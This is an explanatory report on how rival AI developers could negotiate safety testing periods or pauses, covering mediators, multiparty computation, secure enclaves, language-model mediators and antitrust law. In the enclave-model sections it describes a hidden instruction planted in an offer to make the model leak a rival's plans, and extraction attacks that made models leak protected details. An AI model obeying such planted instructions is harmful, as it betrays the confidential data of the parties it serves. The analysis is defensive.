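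The proof shows how the two parties could do the mediator's job themselves. They tell each other their costs and look up what the mediator would have proposed. If the mediator would have chosen at random, each party names a random number between 0 and 1. They add the numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. Neither party can steer the result if the other picks its number at random.

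Openness does no harm here because A's prospects in a race don't depend on C's costs. Learning those costs gives A no reason to reject a proposal it would otherwise accept. In the example with strong and weak developers, learning that C is weak does give A a reason to refuse, so it helps if the mediator doesn't tell A. Hörner and colleagues give this as the reason the results differ.

Some of a developer's secrets mostly concern that developer, such as how long C's investors would tolerate a delay. Others also affect its competitors. For example, the quality of C's unreleased model affects how A would fare in a race. A discreet mediator has more to offer when developers hold secrets of this second kind.

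An earlier analysis of 688 disputes between states found that mediation promoted peaceful settlement. When Fey and Ramsay looked separately at mediators who only relayed information and had no independent source of it, they found no significant effect on the chance of ending a dispute. But mediators may get involved in the hardest disputes, which would make them look less effective than they are.

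A mediator with independent knowledge can do more by giving the parties new information. During a crisis between India and Pakistan in 1990, the US envoy Robert Gates showed both governments evidence, from American intelligence and war games, that neither would gain from a war. The crisis ended without a war, which Fey and Ramsay attribute partly to the new information. An evaluator that had tested several developers' models might similarly show each developer, with the others' permission, that its rivals' safeguards failed in the same way as its own.

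### Whether the parties believe the mediator

A mediator's independent knowledge is useful only if the parties trust what the mediator tells them. During the Falklands crisis of 1982, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig sent an envoy to warn Argentina's leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. Galtieri replied that it would not. The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain and would have had reason to give it even if it had been false.

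Kydd argues that a neutral mediator can have the same problem. A mediator who only wants peace has a reason to tell each side that the other will fight, because both may then make concessions, so each side should discount the warning. A mediator who shares one side's interests is more believable when advising that side to give way, because this mediator would have told that side if the opponent were bluffing.

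Kydd's example is the Kosovo war of 1999. The Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin travelled to Belgrade as Russian officials warned that NATO was preparing a ground invasion, and Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević, accepted NATO's terms. Russia was sympathetic to Serbia, so Milošević had reason to believe the warning. But NATO had already been bombing for more than two months, and Kydd acknowledges a rival account in which the invasion threat was unimportant.

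The three theories differ in what the parties hide, how the mediator learns it and whether the mediator can follow a fixed rule.

| Work | What the parties hide | Source of the mediator's information | Can the mediator commit to a rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hörner and colleagues | Strength, which affects both sides' prospects | The parties | Yes, including a rule to quit |
| Fey and Ramsay | Their own costs | The parties | Not assumed; the mediator follows its own interests |
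| Kydd | Their resolve to fight | Independent sources | No; the mediator says whatever serves its interests |

Kydd's argument implies that it is risky for developers to rely on a mediator who badly wants a deal. Such a mediator might tell C that A will never go below 4 weeks and tell A that C will never go above 3. Each company could reduce the risk by choosing its own trusted adviser to question the mediator and explain the answers. Alternatively, the companies could use a mediator who favours neither side and does not care whether the talks succeed. Fey and Ramsay note that such a mediator, if informed, could credibly tell the truth. A professional on a fixed fee comes closer to this than a campaigning organisation does.

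### Who could mediate between developers

A government body has the authority to bring chief executives to a meeting, and some governments employ people who test frontier models. But officials could use what they heard to write laws, and a court, a legislature or a new minister may override a promise of secrecy. A single country's government would find mediation particularly difficult if the deal needed Chinese developers. A government body would be better at providing technical evidence than at keeping secret the limits of what each developer would accept.

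An industry body, such as the one that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been planning, would have easy access to its members and could borrow their experts. But those experts would be the people rivals most wanted to hide their plans from. If the largest developers paid for the body, smaller ones could reasonably doubt its neutrality, and the public might too. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) already call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

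A nonprofit evaluator would understand the technical terms and might have its own test results. However, it needs developers' cooperation for its ordinary work, which could make it reluctant to press a company hard or to quit as mediator. Donors who favour slowing AI could instead bias it against developers. The evaluator might also have to check compliance with the finished agreement, which would give developers little reason to tell it privately which inspections they fear.

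A retired official or diplomat could quit with less to lose, and may have years of practice at keeping secrets. The main weakness is technical knowledge. Someone who doesn't know how reinforcement learning affects capability could accept a limit on pretraining loss without noticing how little it constrained a developer. Retired officials can also have consulting contracts, shares or political ambitions, so the developers should ask for full disclosure and let any participant veto the appointment.

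The best choice is probably a retired official or professional mediator with a small technical staff. The staff should not work for a developer or take part in later inspections. The developers could each pay the same fixed fee in advance, so that the mediator's pay would not depend on whether the talks succeed. If the fee is too high for a small company, a foundation with no position on the outcome could pay instead. The mediator would need legal advice before carrying any message, since using a go-between does not by itself make coordination between rivals lawful.

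Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, recommend non-partisan funding, trust between participants and facilitators, and confidentiality about who said what. They also suggest considering whether to keep some participants' names secret. They advise organisers to set rules against sharing technical specifics, to avoid spreading knowledge of how to build more capable models. Under such rules, C could say in a private session that its next model would be ready within two months without explaining how it trained the model.

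The guidance needs some adjustment here because it concerns unofficial meetings, mainly between American and Chinese technical experts. Hiding speakers' names can protect them in a large meeting, but with only three developers, A could often guess who had asked for a later start even if the mediator named nobody. The mediator may therefore have to withhold the request itself.

Guest and colleagues also prefer a shared search for the truth to negotiation, whereas private sessions are preparation for bargaining. Developers could use both approaches. They could first meet, with lawyers present, to settle technical questions such as what counts as a test. The mediator could then ask each company separately how many weeks of that test it would accept. Guest and colleagues advise ensuring participants understand the limits of one another's influence, so that they don't feel betrayed when another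 participant's employer acts differently. The same advice applies to a chief scientist who can't make commitments for the company.

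## Keeping the answers secret from the organiser

Whoever opens the offers in a sealed-offer round learns every developer's limits, and could sell them or lose them to a hacker. Developers who don't want to trust a person with this information have three alternatives. They can split each offer among several computers so that none holds a readable copy, send the offers to a sealed part of a processor, or put a language model inside that sealed part to read offers written in ordinary language.

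### Comparing numbers that nobody can read

In secure multiparty computation, several computers work out a result from private numbers without any of them seeing those numbers. One way to do this is secret sharing, which splits each number into pieces that reveal nothing about it on their own.

Suppose A's floor is 4 weeks, C's ceiling is 6, and three separate organisations each run a server. Every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 101, so 115 becomes 14. A picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 37, and sends 4 + 37 to the first server, 4 + 2 × 37 to the second and 4 + 3 × 37 to the third. C does the same with its 6 and its own random number, 58. Each server then subtracts the number A sent it from the number C sent it.

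| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's floor (4) | 41 | 78 | 14 |
| C's ceiling (6) | 64 | 21 | 79 |
| Ceiling minus floor | 23 | 44 | 65 |

The first server can't work out A's floor from 41, because every possible floor would give 41 with some choice of random number. But any two servers can use the last row to find the difference between the offers. Doubling the first server's piece and subtracting the second's gives 2 × 23 − 44 = 2, so the ceiling is 2 weeks above the floor and a deal exists.

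Announcing the gap would give away both offers, so the servers should determine only whether it is negative. One method is to add 16 and write the total as five binary digits. With a ceiling of 6, the total is 16 + 6 − 4 = 18, or 10010. With a ceiling of 3, it is 15, or 01111. As long as both offers are below 16 weeks, the first digit is 1 if they are compatible and 0 if they aren't. The servers can extract that digit without exposing the others by disguising the total with a random number hidden from every server.

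With three developers, the servers make six comparisons, one between each floor and each rival's ceiling. They multiply the resulting digits while the digits are still in pieces. If C's ceiling is 3, five of the digits are 1 and one is 0, so the product is 0. The servers reveal only the product, and it doesn't show which comparison failed. They could run the elimination procedure for conditional offers in the same way.

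Danish farmers used a system of this kind on 14 January 2008 to trade contracts for growing sugar beet. Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues describe it in *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live* as the first large-scale practical use of the technology. Each of the 1,229 bidders stated how much they would buy or sell at each of 4,000 possible prices. Three laptops used about 12 secure comparisons to find the price at which supply met demand. The bidders traded about 25,000 tons of production rights.

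The farmers' problem resembled the developers'. Danisco, the only company processing sugar beet in Denmark, could have used the bids against farmers when it renegotiated their contracts. But the auction could not be run without Danisco, because it administered the contracts and some of them were security for farmers' debts to it. Danisco, the growers' association and the researchers each ran one of the three servers, because a consultancy would have been expensive and the parties would still have had to agree on its security rules. In a survey of bidders, 78% agreed that it was important to keep their bids confidential.

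The Danish system relied on the three organisations to follow the procedure. Any two of them could have pooled their pieces and read every bid, but Bogetoft and colleagues report that none seriously suspected the others of cheating. Frontier developers may be less trusting. If A, B and C ran the servers themselves, A and B could combine their pieces to read C's offer. The developers could ask outside bodies to run the servers, or use stronger protocols that protect an honest party even when all the others cheat. Those protocols need more computing, but the extra computing would hardly matter for a handful of numbers.

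*Efficient and Confidential Reallocation of Contracts*, a later paper on the Danish exchange, lists negotiation among the technology's possible uses, but the parties have to express the negotiation as arithmetic. In principle they could run a language model this way, but it would be extremely slow. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, cite a system that takes about five minutes per token with a model of 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A 400-token reply would take about 33 hours. Developers might accept that delay once, but not for a long exchange or a much larger model.

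### Sealed hardware and its proof

A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, is an isolated part of a processor. It encrypts its memory so that other software on the machine, and in principle the machine's owner, can't read it. An organiser could therefore run the comparison on one computer without being able to see the offers.

Developers would first want to know that the enclave is running the program they approved. It can prove this through a process called remote attestation:

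1. A developer sends the enclave a new random number.
2. The hardware calculates a hash of the program it is running. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters even one character of the program.
3. The hardware signs the hash and the random number together, using a secret key that it protects.
4. The developer checks the signature with the chipmaker's public key. It also checks that the random number is its own, so that nobody can reuse an old proof, and compares the hash with that of the program it reviewed.

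If everything matches, the developer encrypts its offer so that only this enclave can read it. But attestation proves only which program is running, so it won't reveal a flaw that all the developers missed in their review. Bogetoft and colleagues add that a hardware box, unlike their three servers, holds all the private data in readable form, and that somebody still has to install and maintain it.

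Researchers have also broken the hardware repeatedly. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists weaknesses in Intel or AMD enclaves for every year from 2023 to 2025. In October 2025, academics disclosed the TEE.fail attack, which Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says defeats the latest protections from all three major chipmakers. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it came weeks after two other attacks on enclaves. An attacker can steal the keys that sign the proofs, so a program running outside an enclave could pass as one running inside. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix.

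SecurityWeek notes that the attack requires physical access to the machine, so it matters who hosts the enclave. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all rent out suitable machines, but Google would be a party to the negotiation, Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic. The developers would do better to put the machine in a neutral building where each of them could watch it.

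They could also split a secret among enclaves run by different providers, so that thieves would have to break into several. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, calculate how much protection this gives. Suppose stealing a secret worth ω requires k providers to collude, the chance of detecting each break-in is p, and each provider loses C if anyone detects the theft. Each provider gains ω/k with probability (1 − p)^k and otherwise loses C, so the theft doesn't pay if

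ω ≤ k × C × (1 − (1 − p)^k) / (1 − p)^k

If p is one half and C is $10 million, a single enclave protects a secret worth up to $10 million, and three protect one worth up to $210 million. This assumes that the chances of detection are independent, which may be optimistic when one attack works on several makers' chips. Developers can also reduce the risk by submitting less, since a ceiling in weeks is worth much less to a thief than the details of the unreleased model that explain it.

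### A language model that reads the offers

A simple program can compare two numbers, but it can't determine whether A's exemption for "safety research" covers work that C would call capabilities research. One proposal is to use a language model inside an enclave to handle such questions for AI developers.

Each developer would approve the code and the model's instructions, then send an encrypted statement. The statement could describe how close the developer was to its next capability milestone, what it would do if enough others did the same, how it wanted to check compliance, and what it would never accept. The model would look for measures that every developer could accept and report either "deal possible", with the minimum conditions, or "no deal". If there was no deal, the enclave would delete everything.

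The proposal's author had not tested it and acknowledged that combining a language model with rules that reward honest answers was unexplored. A developer could submit a false limit just to see the result. The author also suggested that the model could report how close the parties had come, but with only two developers, that could reveal their exact limits.

Researchers at Google had already described the general approach in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025). They give the example of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. The millionaires agree on a model, a prompt, the kind of number each may enter, and the only two answers the model may give, "first" or "second". The model must keep no memory of the exchange. Shumailov and colleagues call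 the resulting guarantees heuristic because they depend on the model behaving as expected, whereas cryptographers can prove theirs from mathematical assumptions.

Restricting the model's answers prevents it from repeating an offer, but the answers can still leak information. A could hide an instruction in its offer telling the model to answer "no deal" whenever C mentions a launch before April. A would then learn something about C's plans from a two-word reply.

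Duddu and He built a working version and tested it with three open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which answered questions about private documents. When attackers wrote questions designed to extract protected details, the undefended models revealed some in 49% to 100% of their answers. With extra training, and a second model that checked each answer and had it rewritten if necessary, the figure fell to between 0% and 4%. The documents came from standard test collections, so the experiment doesn't show how well the models would judge a safety agreement. Even a 4% chance of a leak could put off a developer whose share price might move if its position became known.

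Alternatively, each developer could send its own AI agent into the enclave to bargain. Stephenson and colleagues model this with an inventor whose idea is worth 100 with an investor's help and 40 without it. If the inventor explains the idea first, the investor can use it without paying, so the inventor keeps it secret and gets 40. Inside an enclave, the inventor's agent can show the idea to the investor's agent, and the enclave deletes the session if either agent withdraws. If the inventor and investor share the gain of 60 equally, the inventor gets 70 and the investor 30. The investor caps what its agent can spend to limit the damage from mistakes. A developer could similarly have a simple program reject any testing period above its ceiling, whatever its agent had agreed.

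Real agents don't yet respond to this protection as the theory requires. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) ran 2,000 trials in which one of ten models represented an inventor, and scored its disclosure from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the prompt described the setting as unprotected and 0.45 when it described an enclave. A valid hardware proof raised the average only to 0.47, while a failed one cut it to 0.09. The models were good at noticing danger, but they gave an unsupported claim of safety almost as much weight as a proven one. In a separate trial with the board game Diplomacy, agents that could negotiate under the deletion guarantee formed fewer and weaker alliances than agents without it.

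### Tests of language models as mediators

Experiments in 2026 suggest that language models can do some of a mediator's work, at least when they have accurate information. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people play an online seller disputing a refund with an AI buyer. Talks failed in 47% of disputes with an AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with an untrained human one, but these differences were not statistically significant. The AI mediators suggested a trade-off at 38% of their opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. Both kinds of mediator could see what each side had said it cared about most, so they didn't have to persuade anyone to reveal it.

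*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation (2026)* tested something closer to the private sessions that developers might hold. A language model prepared 20 people for a negotiation, and human mediators prepared 18. Average trust in the mediator rose from 2.80 to 3.47 with the model and from 3.09 to 3.73 with the human mediators. The groups were small and participants reported their own feelings, so these results are weak evidence of whether a company would reveal its limits.

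Developers who are told only that a deal is possible might still fail to find one. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had ten frontier models bargain with copies of themselves. In one version, the buyer and seller likewise knew only that some price would benefit both. GPT-5.1 agents limited to four messages then reached a deal in 70% of cases, compared with 93% when they knew each other's exact values. For Grok 4.7 agents limited to six messages, knowing the exact values raised the rate from 80% to 100%, but they divided the gains much less evenly.

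Erdogan and colleagues also tried a mediating model in trades of several goods. When they gave it both sides' exact values and the goal of maximising total gain, it came close to the maximum. But a mediator between developers would have to rely on what the developers chose to report.

### When the best mediators belong to the parties

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the most capable language models, and they would be negotiating with one another. C might reasonably worry that A had trained its model to favour A. Attestation would not rule this out if A kept the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) secret. The hash would show that the enclave had loaded a particular file, but C could not examine the file. A would also have to put valuable weights on a shared machine that an attacker might break into.

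An open model avoids some of these problems because every developer can download and test it. Its maker may still be a party, as with Gemma, the Google model that Shumailov and colleagues use as an example. OLMo, which Duddu and He also tested, would be a more neutral choice because it comes from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. But A could run an open model on its own computers and try thousands of wordings until one produced a favourable answer. The organiser could make this harder by preparing a list of models and choosing one at random after everyone had submitted their offers.

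The developers could instead require several models to agree. Suppose each of three models recognises a real deal 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three would recognise it 73% of the time, and at least two would do so 97% of the time. Requiring all three to agree would let a rigged model block a deal, but its maker could do that anyway by refusing to sign. A majority rule would miss fewer deals, though probably more than 3% of them, because models trained on similar text often make similar mistakes. Two models with the same bias could also outvote the third. Each additional model that reads the offers also adds another chance of a leak.

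For a first attempt, the developers would probably do better with a fixed rule. They could agree on the text openly, with a human mediator's help, and keep only a few numbers secret. Each could work out its numbers using its own model on its own computers. The program comparing them would be short enough for every developer to check, and three servers could run it without special hardware. This would miss deals that depend on an unexpected compromise over wording, but nobody would have to trust a rival's model.

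### False answers stay secret too

None of these methods makes developers tell the truth. If C could accept 6 weeks but submits 3, the encryption protects the 3, the servers correctly report "no agreement", and nobody learns that a deal was possible.

Secrecy removes one motive for lying. Bogetoft and colleagues point out that farmers could have bid differently merely because they feared Danisco would misuse their bids. A developer that hides its flexibility for fear of a leak to investors or officials may also be more candid if it trusts the encryption. But a developer that wants better terms still has as much reason to offer less than it would accept, unless the servers apply a rule that discourages this, such as taking the lowest proposed level.

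In Stephenson and colleagues' model, the investor's agent can examine the invention, so the inventor can't easily exaggerate its value. A developer's ceiling can't be checked this way. Duddu and He's system can sign a hash of each private input, which would let an auditor confirm later that C had submitted 3 weeks, but not whether C would have accepted 6.

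## Whether competitors may lawfully take part

Before a developer submits an offer, even one encrypted so that its rivals can't read it, its lawyers will first ask whether submitting it is legal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the basis of the consumers' lawsuit of September 2026, bans any contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". The federal government and the states can enforce it, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

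The ban covers only agreements, so a developer may decide alone to wait 14 days, and a rival may copy it. If the two promise each other the same wait, a court will judge the promise in one of two ways. For most agreements, it applies the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Other agreements are illegal per se, meaning that the court condemns them without considering any justification. These include agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output, and a joint pause looks a lot like a limit on output, as Felstead explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026).

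The legal risk also depends on the form of the promise. Holland & Knight contrast an agreement to slow down together with one to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable. A common testing period falls between the two. If A, B and C agree on tests that every model must pass, and each can use a model as soon as it passes, their agreement resembles a technical standard, which courts usually judge under the rule of reason. If they agree to wait 5 weeks whatever the tests show, they have agreed on a delay. Agreeing on a list of tests is therefore probably safer than agreeing on a number of weeks, though the list is harder to put into a sealed offer.

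### Four versions of a coordinated pause

In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a pause that begins only when a model fails a test:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, and stops publishing related research.
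3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer, perhaps with outside help, investigates the failure and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold.

They described four versions. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, assessed the antitrust risk of each.

| Version | How it works | Who decides when to resume | Risk, according to Felstead |
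|---|---|---|---|
| Legal requirement | A law requires the pause | A regulator | None, because the companies are obeying the law |
| Voluntary pausing | Developers promise nothing but face public pressure | Each developer | Little |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, and one failure pauses them all | The auditor | Significant, but easier to defend than a direct agreement |
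| Pausing agreement | The developers sign a contract with one another, with penalties | The developers together | Considerable, and possibly illegal per se |

Alaga and Schuett found the mutual auditor particularly promising. They suggested that separate contracts with a third party would avoid the antitrust problem, though they noted that they were not antitrust experts. Felstead is less confident, because one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. But an independent auditor using objective tests would help the developers argue that the rule of reason should apply.

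A more awkward problem, identified in Felstead's 2026 article, is that the firm commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties a pause needs to work also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. Developer A's specimen offer, with its evaluator, start date and 60 days' notice, would put much of the plaintiff's case in writing. Removing the inspections would make the document less incriminating, but then A couldn't tell whether C was waiting.

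### Safety as a defence

Safety may not be an acceptable justification even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition produces better results, so the engineers could not defend their ban by arguing that competition was dangerous.

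Developers who claimed that competition makes everyone test too little would be making much the same argument. Felstead sees some room for a different result, because an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never dealt with the companies. A court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause that follows a failed test. But one contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argues that the engineers' case may prevent courts from weighing other benefits against harm to competition at all. A company's lawyers would also have to consider years of expensive litigation, even if they expected to win.

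### When asking is risky

If a sealed-offer round ends in "no agreement", there is no joint safety commitment to challenge. But the developers still agreed to hold the round, which can reveal sensitive information. In 1969 the Supreme Court condemned an arrangement in which cardboard box makers told one another their latest prices on request, even though they had not agreed on what to charge. Felstead's 2025 paper lists projected release dates among the facts that competitors should be careful about sharing, and C's ceiling in weeks could reveal such a date.

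An organiser can reduce this risk by announcing only whether the whole group agrees, preferably to a single period named beforehand. If no period is named, a yes would leave the developers to bargain directly over the number of weeks, which their lawyers would most want to prevent.

A company can also face legal action over a proposal that its rival rejects. Section 1 requires an agreement, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can use a separate ban on "unfair methods of competition" against a company that only invites a rival to collude. In 2006 it brought such a case against Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts, which had described on a call with analysts how it would end a price war if its main rival cooperated. Valassis settled. A promise about safety testing is very different from a price rise, but "we will wait 30 days if you do" is also an offer that depends on a rival's cooperation.

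In a sealed round, no rival receives this invitation directly. In private sessions, whether a rival receives it depends on what the mediator passes on. A mediator who takes one developer's proposal to another is delivering that developer's invitation. If the mediator instead writes a list of packages and reads the same list to everyone, the suggestions are the mediator's own.

The classic case on go-betweens is *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). A cinema operator wrote to eight film distributors, naming all eight in each letter, and asked them to impose the same restrictions on cheaper cinemas. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy without direct evidence that the distributors had spoken to one another, because each had gone along with a plan it knew involved the others.

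Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The mediator is the hub, its dealings with each company are the spokes, and the plaintiff has to prove a "rim", meaning an agreement among the companies themselves. Conditional offers make the rim easy to prove, since A's offer takes effect only if at least two rivals join. The mediator could be liable too. In 2015 a federal appeals court held Apple liable for organising a price-fixing conspiracy among book publishers.

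Replacing the mediator with a program would probably not reduce the antitrust risk. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software used private data from competing landlords to recommend rents. No known ruling covers a sealed-offer round or private sessions about AI safety, so the table below applies these cases by analogy.

| Feature | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which tests a model must pass | How long to hold a model back |
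| Offers | Not binding | Binding as soon as they match |
| Result | Yes or no for the whole group | A midpoint, a gap or each company's answer |
| Proposals | The mediator's own, the same for everyone | One company's, passed to another |
| Reasons for a position | Known only to the mediator | Passed to rivals, especially launch dates |
| After a yes | The developers take the result to a regulator | They all start waiting |

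Binding offers discourage probing, but two matching binding offers to delay a model also form an agreement to delay it. Developers that want to limit the legal risk would have to make non-binding offers and discourage probing in other ways, such as by holding only one round.

Developers have more freedom to discuss what law they would like. Under the Noerr–Pennington doctrine, competitors may jointly petition the government, even for rules that would reduce competition. A mediator could therefore ask each developer how long a compulsory wait it would support. The answers would be an imperfect guide to what developers would agree to voluntarily, because developer C might accept a 6-week wait only if a law also bound every company that refused to negotiate.

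The doctrine wouldn't protect a joint pause while the developers waited for Congress to act. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington had jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. They were free to lobby for higher fees, but the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal.

### European law

EU law bans restrictive agreements and also "concerted practices", in which companies coordinate without reaching a full agreement. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that a single meeting between competitors can be enough for a concerted practice. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), it upheld fines on a consultancy that had organised meetings for a cartel of chemical producers, although the consultancy didn't make or sell the chemicals. The same reasoning could apply to a mediator between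 AI developers.

Agreements about technology can also break the law even when they don't involve prices. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers could reply that they were agreeing to take more care, not less. EU law allows a restrictive agreement if it brings benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, goes no further than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. But the companies have to prove all of this, and a fine can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

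### The dispute over a waiver

In a footnote to his September essay, quoted by Holland & Knight, Amodei suggested that some coordination could need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company's talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no waiver. The two positions may be compatible because, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, those talks seemed to concern cooperation on safety, not a broader agreement to slow down.

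Antitrust officials were unenthusiastic about a waiver. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that two senior Biden administration officials, Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, also thought existing law was sufficient. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. He said none had asked by mid-September, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. By 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

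Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse, but they still think suitably structured safety talks can go ahead until Washington has better leadership. A lawyer who advises businesses also sees room for talks. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more collective safety work than the waiver debate suggests. Most of the Chamber of Commerce's contributors also opposed an exemption in November, but many wanted guidance from the agencies.

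Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a bill much narrower than a waiver for pacing. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to steal data. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Congress had still not passed the defence bill in late November (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*), and it remains unclear whether the final version will include the exemption. Even if it does, the exemption probably wouldn't protect a sealed round on waiting times, because a developer's ceiling of 6 weeks is not information about a threat.

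If the proposal is left out of the defence bill, its supporters will have to start again in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies had already questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers.

There is also no current official guidance on collaboration between competitors. The agencies withdrew their guidelines in December 2024. They opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026 and took comments until May, but had issued no replacement by the middle of the year, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. The Justice Department published guidance on AI on 3 December, but Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, describes it as advice on companies' own compliance with existing law. Developers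 planning a round in December 2026 should therefore assume that the ordinary rules apply.

### The cartel objection

Some critics think a safety agreement would be a cartel. As aicentral points out, the developers compete in the same areas where they cooperate on safety. A company that helps design a test can influence whether and when a rival's model passes it. The leaders could choose tests that suited their own models and cost more than a newcomer could afford. They could also spend less on computing power without worrying that a faster rival would take their customers.

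Shared investors could make this more tempting. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and also develops its own AI products, so it has less to gain from fierce competition with OpenAI.

Other industries have given critics reason for suspicion. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the main American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay introducing them. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. A cartel could also use the methods described in the earlier sections, because its members need to find terms they can all accept without revealing too much to one another.

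Felstead accepts that there is good reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors, and opposes a general exemption. But he argues that a carefully limited mechanism could allow safety coordination without protecting ordinary collusion. Kanter thinks AI companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products. This is convincing when a company can fix a fault in its own model, but less so when the danger comes from the speed of the race, which no company can change by pausing alone.

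The developers could make their agreement much less useful as a cartel by letting independent evaluators choose the tests, admitting any company on the same terms, publishing the final text, setting an expiry date, and refusing to discuss prices, customers or products. An agreement to slow down would still save the leaders money and make customers wait longer for better models, so the objection remains strong against a broad exemption for pacing. It is weaker against shared tests that let each company proceed as soon as its model passes.

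### Safeguards and their cost in secrecy

Before holding a round, the developers could describe it to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. Neither would prevent a lawsuit by a private party or a state attorney general, and a new administration could take a different position. The department normally publishes both the request and its reply. That would be acceptable for the rules of a round but not for the offers, so the developers should ask for a letter before anyone submits one.

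The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partially protects joint research and standard-setting. Courts must judge the work it covers under the rule of reason, and participants who notify the agencies can limit damages to the plaintiff's actual losses. Felstead thinks the Act could cover joint work on safety tests, but probably not a pause, because it excludes agreements that restrict the supply of products. Notifying the agencies also makes the participants' names and the venture's aims public.

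Inviting an official to the sessions would make it harder for the developers to discuss prices unnoticed, but it wouldn't make an unlawful agreement lawful. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that officials had known about their scheme to raise prices. The Supreme Court ruled that informal approval gave them no immunity. To keep the developers' limits private, an official could observe the joint meetings, where the developers agree on the procedure, but not the private sessions.

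The Defense Production Act goes further by providing an antitrust defence for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and supervises for national defence. The government used it to coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic, but whether a pause in AI development would qualify is uncertain. The companies are willing to sign a public document with the government, as shown by the White House accord described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). However, that accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, which are less sensitive than the pace of development.

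Antitrust lawyers should approve the questions, attend any joint meetings and stop discussion of prices, customers or launch dates. In private sessions, C may need to mention a launch date to explain its position, so the mediator's lawyer should check every message before it goes to another company.

Combining the answers helps less than it would in a larger industry. The agencies' health care guidance, which they withdrew in 2023, described when competitors could safely share price and cost data. A third party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old. Each statistic had to combine figures from at least five providers, with none contributing more than 25%, and no individual provider's figures could be identifiable. A round among A, B and C would have too few participants, and their offers would concern future plans rather than past data.

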